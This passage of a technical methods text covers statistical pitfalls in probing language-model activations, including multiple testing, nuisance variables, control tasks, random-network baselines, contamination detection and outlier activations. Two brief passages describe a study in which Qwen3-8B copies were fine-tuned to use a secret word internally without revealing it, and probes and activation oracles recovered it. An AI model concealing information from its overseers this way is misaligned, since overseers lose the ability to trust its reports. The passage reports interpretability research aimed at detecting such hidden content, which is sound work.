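Hai and Li found that 176 of 216 combinations of model, attribute and purity were significant before they widened the null, and 162 afterwards. Of those 162, 159 remained significant under Benjamini–Hochberg but only 109 under Bonferroni. Every dataset contained some marked sentences, so the 53 results that Bonferroni removed were probably real signals.

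False discovery control can still greatly reduce power when only a few tests have small p-values. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) compared the behaviour of six language models in 330 tests, of which 124 remained significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. Its power analysis used a significance level of 0.001 to represent this correction. For a behaviour that one model shows on 30% of prompts and another never shows, power was 1.7% with 20 prompts and 92% with 50. At an uncorrected 5% level, power with 20 prompts would have been 58%.

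The maximum statistic is usually the better choice for testing whether any layer encodes the concept, because a single false positive would make the answer wrong. False discovery control suits a map of which layers encode it, where a few wrong entries do little harm. It doesn't justify picking one layer from the map and treating its result as significant at the 5% level.

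## Whether a positive result is about the concept

A permutation test can have exactly the stated false positive rate and still detect something other than the concept. If the two classes differ in length, topic or writing style, rejecting the null hypothesis is correct even if the activations carry no information about the concept.

### Small differences in large samples

A *nuisance variable* is a property other than the concept that differs between the two classes. Suppose positive passages are on average 0.1 standard deviations longer than negative ones, and one direction in activation space tracks length almost perfectly. A probe that uses this direction has a true AUC of 0.53. Its measured AUC is significantly above chance at the 5% level 21% of the time with 300 held-out examples, 46% with 1,000 and more than 99.9% with 10,000. Collecting more data to detect a weak concept therefore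 also makes it easier to mistake a weak nuisance variable for the concept.

With 36,000 test examples, as in Wu and Wei's experiments, a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations is enough for 80% power. If passage lengths have a standard deviation of 20 words, that is just over half a word. Together, twenty-five independent nuisance variables that each differ by 0.1 standard deviations give a separation of 0.5 and an AUC of up to 0.64. A probe with the right direction would detect this with about 110 examples.

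A stricter significance level helps only until the sample is large enough for the result to pass it. Researchers instead have to ask whether something other than the concept could have produced the score, using different controls to test different possibilities.

| Control | Null hypothesis |
| --- | --- |
| Shuffled labels | Activations and labels are independent |
| Control task | The probe does no better on the concept than on arbitrary labels that it has to memorise |
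| Text-only baseline | The probe does no better than a classifier that uses only simple features of the text |
| Matched pairs | Activations do not show which passage in a pair is the positive one |
| Held-out topics | What the probe learned does not carry over to new topics |
| Randomly initialised network | The probe does no better on the trained network than on an untrained one with the same architecture |

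### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's accuracy reflects the activations or the probe's own ability to learn the task. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns one of 45 grammatical tags to each word. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined *selectivity* as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

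They tested activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, and from an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | MLP | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

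The MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, but it memorised random tags far better. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

Probes on ELMo's second layer are hardly more accurate than probes on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang argue that the layer is more informative than it looks, because word identity is harder to read from it, so the probe must rely on something else to predict the real tags. This argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the control task measures how well a probe can memorise words, not whether it did so on the real task.

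Control tasks also don't reveal nuisance variables. If positive passages are longer, a probe that reads length will predict the real labels well and arbitrary labels badly, so it will have high selectivity. For labels that apply to whole passages, the closest equivalent of the control task is to give each topic or author a random label and test the probe on new passages from the same topics or authors. If each passage instead gets its own random label, nothing the probe learns about the labels will help it on new passages, so a score consistently above chance points to a leak between training and test data.

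### Text-only baselines

Abdelwahab and colleagues' probe for ambition was 92% accurate at the last layer of Llama-3-8B, compared with 87% for a probe on averaged word vectors. Eight test passages are usually enough to distinguish 92% accuracy from chance. Showing that the first probe is more accurate than the second takes about 340 passages with McNemar's test, if the two disagree on 11% of them. Researchers should plan for this larger test set from the start.

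A probe that can't beat a text-only baseline may still be detecting the concept rather than a nuisance. A passage about ambition contains some words because of its subject, and a model may well represent ambition by collecting such words. For this kind of concept, a baseline is easier to interpret if it uses only features that shouldn't express the concept, such as length, punctuation and source. The situation is simpler when the label isn't a property of the text, such as whether a passage was in the model's training data, because any success of a text-only classifier then comes from differences in how the two sets were assembled.

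### Matched pairs and held-out groups

Matched pairs, such as Wu and Wei's minimal pairs, remove most differences in topic and style. They also increase power. If the probe scores of the two passages in a pair have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between the scores has a fifth of the variance it would have for unrelated passages, so the test needs about a fifth as many examples.

However, pairing also makes the test more sensitive to any nuisance that remains. Suppose the edit that creates each positive passage adds one word. In unpaired data where length has a standard deviation of 20 words, this difference is 0.05 standard deviations, which is hard to notice. Within pairs, the positive passage is longer every time. The edits therefore need as much checking as the passages. In this example, they can be varied so that some positives are longer and others shorter.

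Testing on held-out topics guards against a probe that learned the topics instead of the concept, but not against a nuisance that is the same in every topic. Sometimes the group to hold out is a copy of the model. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Qwen3-8B for each of five secret words, training each copy to use its word internally without revealing it. Linear probes identified the word with nearly perfect accuracy, even in conversations unrelated to it. But activations from the same copy were in both the training and test folds, so the probes may have learned to recognise the copies, as they note. Training on three copies for each word and testing on the fourth would rule this out, though 20 copies are a small sample.

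### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They found "active" regions because standard analyses at the time did not correct for testing thousands of regions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It uses "dead salmon" for cases in which a method finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, such as a network with random weights.

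In the paper's first example, a BERT model with random weights processes 300 sentences from film reviews. Many directions in its activations correlate with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicts sentiment better than chance. According to the paper, the correlations would probably not remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. The probe's performance is harder to dismiss because it is well above chance, although it is not unusually high for a random network.

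The proposed remedy is a test with a different null hypothesis. The researcher trains the same probe on B copies of the network with fresh random weights, counts how many copies score at least as well as the trained network, and calculates the p-value as in a permutation test. The paper applies this test with 20 random copies to three tasks:

- **Sentiment in BERT, 1,000 sentences.** Every layer of the trained model was well above chance, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. The advantage over the random copies did tend to grow in later layers.
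- **Parts of speech in BERT, 500 sentences.** Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies.
- **The location of named places in Pythia-160M.** Here the random copies kept the trained word vectors, which already predicted latitude and longitude to some extent. The last layers of the trained model did much better than the random copies.

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer is significant only if the trained network beats every copy. No layer could remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, because that would take at least 239 copies. The small number of copies may partly explain the sentiment result.

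The paper also recommends other null models, including networks with only one block randomised, partly trained networks and random rotations of the activations. A random rotation doesn't affect the performance of a linear probe with a ridge penalty unless the researcher rescales the coordinates, so it can test only claims about individual neurons or coordinates. Probing a partly trained network shows whether the information appeared early or late in training.

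The paper also treats an explanation as an estimate, which should come with a stated target, a measure of uncertainty and a test against alternatives. The deeper problem, it argues, is that the data often don't single out one explanation. Many different probes can fit the same activations equally well, and more precise estimates don't show which of them reflects how the network works.

### Why decoding from a random network need not be an error

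A transformer with random weights preserves the information in its input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a standard transformer with random initial weights gives any two different prompts different last-token activations, with probability one. The difference between the activations is a smooth function of the weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Some choice of weights makes the activations differ, which rules out the first case. Ordinary training preserves the property. The researchers also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six trained models. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves a similar result for every layer of a randomly initialised transformer.

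These theorems don't prove that a linear probe can read the information, but one can read sentiment because a random network gives each word its own random vector, and an average of these vectors preserves a good deal of information about which words occur. The probe can then learn that "awful" indicates negative sentiment. The random BERT works as a rough bag-of-words classifier, and the probe's positive result correctly shows that its activations carry information about sentiment.

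Concluding that the network learned to represent sentiment is a mistake, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes as a mismatch between what the researcher measured and what the researcher claims. Anyone who claims that training produced the representation has to account for the random network, but someone who only wants to monitor sentiment can ignore it if the probe works on new text.

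If a probe is no more accurate on a trained network than on a random one, that is also only weak evidence that training had no effect. Training may make word identity harder to read from the activations and more abstract information easier to read, and the two effects can cancel out in the probe's accuracy. Hewitt and Liang interpret the similar accuracies of ELMo's second layer and the untrained network this way.

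### Case study: detecting benchmark contamination

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses probes to look for *benchmark contamination*, where a model's training data included the questions of a test later used to evaluate it. The probe is trained to distinguish a suspect set of questions from a reference set that the model has probably not seen. If the model represents familiar text differently, the probe should succeed, but it can also succeed if the two sets differ in some other way.

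Braun therefore requires the sets to be exchangeable, which here means that without contamination, someone who sees only the text of a question should not be able to guess better than chance which set it came from. There are three ways to meet this requirement:

- **Random assignment.** The researcher splits one pool of questions at random before training and adds only one half to the training data. This meets the requirement exactly.
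- **A commissioned twin.** Writers produce new questions that closely match the originals, as they did for GSM1k, a copy of the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K.
- **A held-out part of the same corpus.** The reference set comes from the validation split of the model's training corpus. This works only if the two splits have the same mix of text.

Many existing datasets fail because they compare text from before and after a model's training cut-off. Braun measured the problem with a classifier that uses averaged word vectors, short character sequences, simple statistics such as length, and the likelihood of the text under an unrelated model. This classifier was about 86% accurate on WikiMIA, which is split by date, but only 49% to 52% accurate on training and validation text from the Pile, the corpus used for the Pythia models. An earlier contamination probe reached an AUC of 0.70 on WikiMIA but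 only 0.54 and 0.52 on two datasets with random assignment. The date split probably explains much of the probe's apparent success.

Braun also reads activations at the end of the question, before the answer appears. Contamination makes a model more likely to know the answer, so a probe applied after the answer could detect the model's competence rather than contamination. The probe would then only duplicate the higher benchmark score that contamination is supposed to explain.

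#### The adjusted statistic

Correcting the probe's accuracy by subtracting that of the text-only classifier, then taking the best layer, can produce many false positives, because a badly trained classifier leaves part of the nuisance in the result. In simulations without contamination, the false positive rate was 3% when the text-only classifier had 96 features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. The extra features made the classifier harder to train, so its accuracy fell from 65% to 61% and then to 57%, although the difference between the two sets of questions stayed the same.

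Braun's alternative compares layers with one another by taking a weighted sum of their accuracies. The weights are negative for early layers and positive for later ones, and they add up to zero, so subtracting the same baseline from every layer's accuracy doesn't change the sum. The statistic measures whether the two sets become easier to tell apart in later layers, as they might if the model recognised one of them.

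This works only if surface differences are equally easy to detect at every layer, which they aren't. Braun therefore estimates their profile from a *placebo* comparison. Half of the reference set is compared with the suspect questions. The other half is split into two groups that differ in a surface feature, with the split chosen so that the groups are about as easy to distinguish by their word vectors as the two original sets. Neither group contains suspect questions, so their profile shows what surface differences alone produce. If Aℓ is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ in the real comparison and Pℓ its accuracy in the placebo comparison, the final statistic is

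T = Σℓ wℓ(Aℓ − Pℓ)

The table shows simulated false positive rates at a stated level of 5%, for the designs that Braun rejected and for their replacements.

| Rejected design | False positives | Replacement | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best layer minus a text-only baseline with 1,200 features | 99% | Weighted comparison of layers | 2.5% |
| Assuming a flat profile when surface differences become 50% easier to detect with depth | 72% | Subtracting the placebo profile | 5% |
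| Resampling questions without retraining the probe | 3–9% | Permutation test that retrains the probe | 2–2.5% |
| Placebo comparison with half as many questions | 22% | Placebo comparison of equal size | 7% |

Most settings used only 40 to 60 simulated datasets, so a 5% false positive rate means two or three false positives. The simulations clearly rule out the worst designs, but there are too few to tell whether the final design's rate is 5% or 10%.

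On real models, placebo accuracy varied across layers by 13 to 29 percentage points for WikiMIA, where the sets differed, but by only 3 to 4 points for the Pile. All four tests on the Pile were negative. Braun's method gave no result for WikiMIA because the sets were not exchangeable.

#### From p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745

The most informative test used models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. They had added a random subset of PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, to the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, with either 7 or 50 copies of each question. The text-only classifier was 51% accurate, as expected with random assignment. Braun ran four tests, some on the whole record and others on only the question.

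| Copies in training data | Text the probe reads | p, placebo profile treated as exact | p, with its uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | Whole record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Whole record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |

One result was significant at first, and it would have survived a Bonferroni correction for four tests (4 × 0.0075 = 0.03). But it was suspicious because seven copies should leave a weaker trace than 50, and because the statistic had the opposite sign when the probe read only the question. The comparison of layers was also significant only after the placebo correction.

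The permutation test shuffled the labels in the real comparison but kept the placebo profile fixed, even though that profile is an estimate that depends on how the reference questions are split. Braun repeated the split with eight random seeds, and the standard deviation across these splits was 1.31 times that of the null distribution. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the correct standard deviation is √(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65 times the one used in the test. A p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result 2.43 standard deviations above the null mean. Dividing by 1.65 gives 1.48, or a p-value of about 0.07. Braun also added random noise of the measured size to the null distribution and got a p-value of 0.0745.

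The new p-value is uncertain because eight splits give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, the 95% interval for that standard deviation corresponds to p-values from about 0.03 to 0.20. Braun seems right to have reported no verdict.

The problem did not appear in the simulations because Braun had split the reference questions by a close measure of the variable that made the two sets differ. In real text, nobody knows that variable exactly, so the researcher must use a substitute, which makes the split more arbitrary. When Braun used a poorer substitute in the simulations, the standard deviation of the correction rose about twentyfold.

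The correction was unnecessary for the PIQA models. With random assignment, every labelling is equally likely if the model treats both halves alike, so an ordinary permutation test is valid without adjusting for nuisance variables. The placebo profile only added noise. Researchers who can assign examples at random should do so and use the simpler test. When random assignment isn't possible, the null distribution should include the uncertainty of any estimated correction.

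### Correlated concepts

Controls for length and style don't help if the concept is correlated with another meaningful concept in the dataset. Suppose positive sentiment and scientific subject matter each occur in half of the passages, and their labels have correlation ρ. A probe that detects only scientific subject matter then predicts sentiment with accuracy (1 + ρ)/2, which is 75% when ρ = 0.5 and 95% when ρ = 0.9.

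Only passages where the labels disagree can separate the two explanations, because a probe for sentiment should do well on them and a probe for science should do worse than chance. A test set of 1,000 passages has 250 of these if the correlation is 0.5, but only 50 if it is 0.9. Researchers who know about the second concept can collect more of them, but they can't do this for a correlated concept they haven't thought of.

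Moderate correlations between concepts in the training data may do little harm if the concept being probed is easy to detect. Mueller and colleagues varied the correlation between concepts in generated sentences and found that probes recovered each concept about equally well at correlations up to 0.5, but less well beyond that. The sentences were simple and the signals strong, so correlations could do much more harm when a concept's signal is weak.

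### High accuracy with the wrong direction

A probe's direction may differ from the concept's direction even if the probe is highly accurate. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed this in *Probing the Probes* for 148 object concepts in ResNet50, an image-recognition network. For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object, such as a horse, and 50 without it. They then collected images that this probe wrongly classified as containing the object, and used them as the positives for a second probe, so none of the second probe's training images contained the object. On real test images, the second probes were 74% accurate on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The average cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62.

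The accuracy is the stronger evidence, because part of the similarity follows from the design. Both probes used the same negative images, and the first probe selected the second one's positives, so some of the first probe's noise carried over to the second. Which features count as spurious is also debatable. Cows and horses both have four legs and a hide, and a good representation of "horse" might include those features.

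More data doesn't correct this kind of misalignment. Suppose the concept and a nuisance each separate the classes by one standard deviation, along perpendicular directions with equal noise. The most accurate linear probe gives them equal weight, so its cosine with the concept's direction is 0.71 even with unlimited examples. Its AUC is 0.84, compared with 0.76 for a probe that uses only the concept, so choosing the probe with the highest AUC would favour the misaligned direction.

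### Decodable information and information the model uses

Even a probe that isolates the right concept doesn't show that the model uses it. The concept could be easy to decode along a direction that has little effect on the model's next-token prediction. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) leaves open how recoverable information relates to the directions that affect prediction.

A probe can give a positive result for information that a model contains but usually doesn't report. Bersia and Gaintseva trained *activation oracles*, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, to read the copies with secret words. For copies that gave hints about their word, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the word 94% of the time, while oracles trained on copies with the same secret word named it only 35% of the time. Linear probes could still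 decode the word from activations inside the oracles that scored 35%.

To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. They can remove the probe's direction or move activations along it, then compare the effect with that of equally large changes along random directions. They also need to check whether the change affects other concepts. Mueller and colleagues chose the SAE feature most closely correlated with each concept and increased its activation. According to probes at the final layer, this usually changed the intended concept but also changed others. The average ratio of the intended effect to the sum of the unintended ones ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of SAE and the correlation in the training data. The same features had looked specific to single concepts when the researchers measured only correlations.

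A negative result from an intervention can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that removing one component may leave a model's behaviour unchanged because another component compensates. A positive result shows that the direction can influence the output, but a large change may push activations outside the range that ordinary text produces. Small changes on natural inputs are therefore better evidence of what the model normally does, though detecting their effects takes larger samples.

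## Where real activations break the assumptions

Most of the formulas so far assume that activations are Gaussian, that their coordinates are independent and equal in scale, and that the concept changes only the mean. Real activations violate all three assumptions. A permutation test keeps its false positive rate if the researcher shuffles labels among independent units, because shuffling leaves the activations unchanged. However, its power can be much lower or higher than the formulas predict. Tests that take their threshold from a formula can also produce too many false positives.

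### A few enormous coordinates

According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), Timkey and van Schijndel first reported in 2021 that some coordinates of GPT-2's activations are extremely large. Later studies, described in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), found that a handful of coordinates reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size at a single token position and hardly change from one input to the next. Researchers call these values *massive activations*.

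Massive activations are still common. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran about 19.5 million tokens through 24 recent open models. They counted a value as massive if its magnitude was above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median for the same token. By their count, 20 of the 24 models had such values, although two of the 20 fall below the 1,000-times threshold according to the medians they report.

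| Model | Largest value | Median size in the same token | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.4 | 280 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.0 | 2,650 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.1 | 5,630 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.9 | 7,240 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 |

Parameter count doesn't predict peak size well. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size. Training also matters. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained without the usual outliers by changing the optimiser. But in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), small models given a separate, protected channel for their answers developed the same start-token outlier inside it. Researchers should therefore check for outliers in each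 model they probe.

A huge value that never changes does no harm, because it is the same in both classes. But mean pooling can make it vary with the length of the passage. If the first token of every passage has a value of 13,248 in one coordinate of Qwen2.5-7B, averaging over 100 tokens gives about 132 in that coordinate, and averaging over 120 tokens gives about 110. By comparison, 90% of values in the layer that Chen and colleagues describe are smaller than 1.4. The averaged coordinate therefore measures passage length almost perfectly, so any difference in length between the classes becomes very easy to detect.

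Even if the classes have the same lengths, the coordinate adds noise. If its standard deviation is 30 times that of each of the other 3,583 coordinates, then by the earlier formula, a direct test of means on the raw activations needs about 15 times as many examples. A probe built from the raw difference in means also gets worse, because noise in that one coordinate dominates the probe's weights.

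The false positive rate also changes if the test uses a Gaussian threshold. That threshold is meant for a sum over many coordinates of similar importance, but here the sum is practically the square of a single coordinate. The real rate is 6.8% at a stated level of 5%, and about 2% at a stated level of 0.1%, which a researcher might use to correct for testing many layers.

Leaving the first token out of the average removes most of the problem, and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives the coordinates equal weight. Both steps are worth taking because massive activations are distinct from ordinary outlier coordinates, as *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Outlier coordinates can be large throughout a text, so dropping one token doesn't remove them.

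Outliers can also mislead researchers who reduce the number of dimensions before probing. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted the *principal components* needed to cover a given share of the variance. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, one component covered at least 90% of the variance, while Llama-3.1-8B needed 2,051. The difference may be because Llama's tokenizer puts a start marker before the text, and the massive activation occurs on that marker. In the other three models, it would occur on the first word of the sentence.

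Linear probes for grammatical features such as tense and number were about 90% accurate or better at nearly every depth in English, including in layers where one direction had almost all the variance. In those layers, keeping only enough components to cover 90% of the variance would have left one direction and probably lost the features.

### Skew and heavy tails

Standardising a coordinate corrects its scale but leaves the shape of its distribution unchanged, so rare extreme values can still make a concept harder to detect. Suppose a concept shifts a coordinate by 0.5 standard deviations, and the coordinate jumps to +50 or −50 in 1% of examples for unrelated reasons. These jumps raise its standard deviation from 1 to about 5.1, which increases the number of examples a t-test needs from about 100 to about 2,600. A rank test needs about 110 even with the jumps, because a jump can move an example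 no further than the end of the ranking. Clipping values at a limit based on the middle of the distribution reduces the influence of the jumps in a similar way.

Skew can produce false positives, especially when one class is small. With 10 positives and thousands of negatives, a coordinate's z-score depends mainly on the average of the 10 positive values. If the values follow a strongly skewed distribution such as the exponential, the chance of a z-score above 4.37 is about 1 in 2,100, compared with 1 in 160,000 for normally distributed values. Across 4,096 independent coordinates like this, the maximum test would give a false positive 86% of the time at a stated level of 5%. The problem is most likely with neurons or SAE features that are near zero on most inputs. Balancing the classes cancels the effect of skew but not of heavy tails, while a permutation threshold corrects for both.

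Another remedy is to calculate p-values from ranks. Rateike and colleagues did this because activations in some layers can be highly skewed. Their subset scan ranks each activation against those from reference inputs, so it requires no assumption about the distribution's shape. But very small p-values require many reference inputs. Reaching the maximum test's threshold for 4,096 coordinates would take about 82,000. They used only p-value cut-offs between 0.05 and 0.5, which require far fewer inputs but don't reflect how extreme the most extreme values are.

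The simplest option is to keep only the sign of each coordinate. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) trained a classifier to detect toxic text from the signs of activations in eight models, weighting each sign by how often it occurred in toxic and harmless text. At its best layer, it reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for a linear probe on the full activations. Signs therefore preserve most of the information about toxicity, but toxicity is a strong signal. For a weak shift in a Gaussian coordinate centred on zero, a sign-based test needs about 57% more examples than a test on the full values. If a coordinate is always positive, as an outlier coordinate may be, its sign carries no information unless the researcher first subtracts the median.

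### Correlated coordinates

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that Llama-3.3-70B's activations on statements and dialogues had an effective dimension below 100, although d is 8,192. By contrast, Nalagatla and colleagues found less than 0.006 bits of mutual information between the signs of any two coordinates, and treat coordinates as practically independent.

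The two findings are compatible, because many tiny correlations add up. One common definition of effective dimension for standardised coordinates is

d_eff = d / (1 + (d − 1)ρ²)

where ρ is the typical (root mean square) correlation between two coordinates. If ρ = 0.1, the signs of two Gaussian coordinates have only about 0.003 bits in common, yet 8,192 coordinates have an effective dimension of 99, and 4,096 have one of 98.

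Such correlations invalidate thresholds calculated for independent coordinates. The sum-of-squares test for 4,096 coordinates rejects when the total exceeds 4,246. With ρ = 0.1, the total's standard deviation is about 590 instead of 90. If the variance is spread equally over 98 directions, the false positive rate is about 38%.

Higher Criticism and Berk–Jones have the same problem because they compare the number of large z-scores with a binomial distribution. In the earlier example, 24 of the 4,096 z-scores were beyond ±3, which gave a Higher Criticism score of 3.9. The z-scores have the same correlations as the coordinates, so they tend to be large together. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the standard deviation of the count rises from 3.3 to 8.5 and the score falls to 1.5, which is unremarkable.

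Sun and Lin studied this problem for sets of correlated genetic variants. Their *generalized Berk–Jones* test replaces the binomial distribution with one that has the right mean and variance for correlated counts. In 20 million simulations at a stated level of 1%, its false positive rate was between 0.85% and 0.97%. The correction also matters for power. When three quarters of the variants had pairwise correlations of 0.3, the ordinary Berk–Jones test, even with a valid threshold, needed p-values several orders of magnitude smaller than the other tests did to reject based on the few largest z-scores.

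Sun and Lin wanted a formula because permutation is slow at the very strict significance levels used in genetics. For most probing studies, shuffling the labels is easier. It keeps each activation vector intact, so the shuffled data have the same correlations between activation dimensions as the real data.

Correlations can raise or lower power, depending on where the concept lies. Suppose nearly all the variance of 4,096 standardised coordinates is in 98 directions. If a concept with a separation of 1 lies in those directions, the direct test of means needs about 140 examples, compared with 900 without correlations. If the concept lies in a direction with one hundredth of the average variance, the same test needs more than half a million examples, because the noise from the other directions is much larger than the signal.

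Low-variance directions also make it hard to compare probes. Ying and colleagues trained probes for truthfulness on one kind of statement and tested them on others. They measured the similarity of two probes with weights w₁ and w₂ as

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. It explained 98% of the variation in AUC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Two probes can have very different weights in directions where activations hardly vary and still score every text almost identically. A low cosine between probes trained on different samples may therefore exaggerate how noisy they are.

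### Whitening when there are more dimensions than examples

*Whitening* multiplies activations by Σ^(−1/2), which removes their correlations and makes their variance 1 in every direction. Suppose two coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, and a concept shifts only the first, by 0.5 standard deviations. A probe based on the difference in means uses only the first coordinate and has an AUC of 0.64. After whitening, the best probe uses the second coordinate to subtract most of the noise in the first, and its AUC rises to 0.79.

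The difference in means is the best linear direction when the noise is equal in every direction, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes. Language model activations don't always seem to meet this condition. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found cases where the two classes overlapped considerably along the difference in means but a linear classifier separated them fairly well.

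However, whitening requires an estimate of Σ, and when n is no larger than d, the estimate has no inverse. A common workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which whitens only the directions in which the sample varies. But if a researcher whitens all n examples together this way, every example ends up the same distance from every other. The squared distance between the means of two classes of equal size is then 4(n − 1)/n for every labelling. Because the real labels give the same distance as shuffled ones, the p-value is always 1 and the test has zero power.

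Regularisation avoids this by adding a constant to the variance in every direction before inverting. This still whitens the high-variance directions but leaves the low-variance ones mostly unwhitened. A ridge penalty in a linear probe has a similar effect, which is one reason tuning it matters.

Another solution is to estimate Σ from unlabelled text, which is usually easy to get. The covariance of unlabelled text includes the concept's own effect, but this changes only the length of the best weight vector, not its direction. With 41,000 passages and d = 4,096, the estimated variances range from about half to 1.7 times their true values, which is accurate enough for most purposes. The unlabelled text has to resemble the labelled examples, since a different mix of topics would have a different covariance.

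### Classes with different covariances

A concept may also change how much activations vary. If the positive and negative classes have covariances Σ₁ and Σ₀, the AUC of a linear probe on Gaussian activations becomes

AUC(w) = Φ(w·δ / √(wᵀ(Σ₁ + Σ₀)w))

The earlier formula still works if the average of the two covariances replaces Σ. For example, if the class means are 1 apart, the AUC is 0.76 when both standard deviations are 1, but 0.62 when they are 1 and 3.

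The effect on false positives depends on the class sizes. Suppose the means are equal, but the positives make up 10% of the examples and have three times the standard deviation of the negatives. A test of means that pools the two variances, or shuffles the labels, then has a false positive rate of about 22% instead of the stated 5%. Balancing the classes or estimating each variance separately largely corrects this.

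### Concepts that do not shift the mean

In the extreme case, a concept leaves the mean unchanged. Suppose one coordinate is +1 when a passage uses positive words and −1 when it uses negative ones, and another is +1 for a good situation and −1 for a bad one. All four combinations are equally common, and a passage is ironic if exactly one of the two coordinates is +1. Irony is then the *exclusive-or* of positive words and a good situation.

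| Words | Situation | Label | Product of the coordinates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | Sincere | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | Sincere | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | Ironic | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | Ironic | −1 |

Both class means are (0, 0), so logistic regression learns weights of zero. Any linear score is symmetric around zero in both classes, so every linear probe has an AUC of exactly 0.5. A straight line can cut off one corner of the square and classify 75% of passages correctly, but training with a convex loss won't produce that line. The product of the two coordinates separates the classes perfectly because the classes differ in the correlation between the coordinates.

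A concept can be spread over several directions and still be linear. Ying and colleagues found five perpendicular directions that each separated true from false statements well across all the domains they tested. One linear probe can combine such directions as long as the class means differ.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, developed a probe for concepts that depend non-linearly on several directions. It fits a kernel regression, which predicts an example's label from those of similar examples. It then measures which directions in activation space affect the predictions most, gives them more weight when measuring similarity, and fits the regression again. The table shows the probe's accuracy on the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The task is to detect hallucinations, except on HaluEval-Wild, where it is to detect the type of question likely to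 cause them.

| Dataset | Kernel probe | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaluEval, questions and answers | 91.6% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| HaluEval, general | 82.0% | 78.6% | 71.0% |
| FAVA | 63.9% | 62.6% | 57.8% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2% | 68.6% | 67.9% |

The kernel probe was clearly better than linear regression only on the general HaluEval task. On the last two datasets, the two methods differed by less than the variation between random splits. Linear regression that combined all layers beat the single-layer kernel probe on three of the four tasks, so using more layers seems to have helped at least as much as non-linearity.

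With less data, non-linear probes usually do worse. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li) compared probes on 300 sentences. The median AUC was 0.015 lower for a small neural network than for a linear probe, and 0.068 lower for a support vector machine with a non-linear kernel. The neural network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 AUC in four of the 72 settings, and the support vector machine did so in none. The concepts tested had a large shift in the mean, so the experiment gives little evidence about how often concepts like the irony example occur in language models.

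### Kernel two-sample tests

A *kernel two-sample test* can detect any difference between two distributions, given enough data. It measures the similarity of two activations x and y with a kernel such as exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2h²)), where the bandwidth h determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The statistic, called the *maximum mean discrepancy*, is

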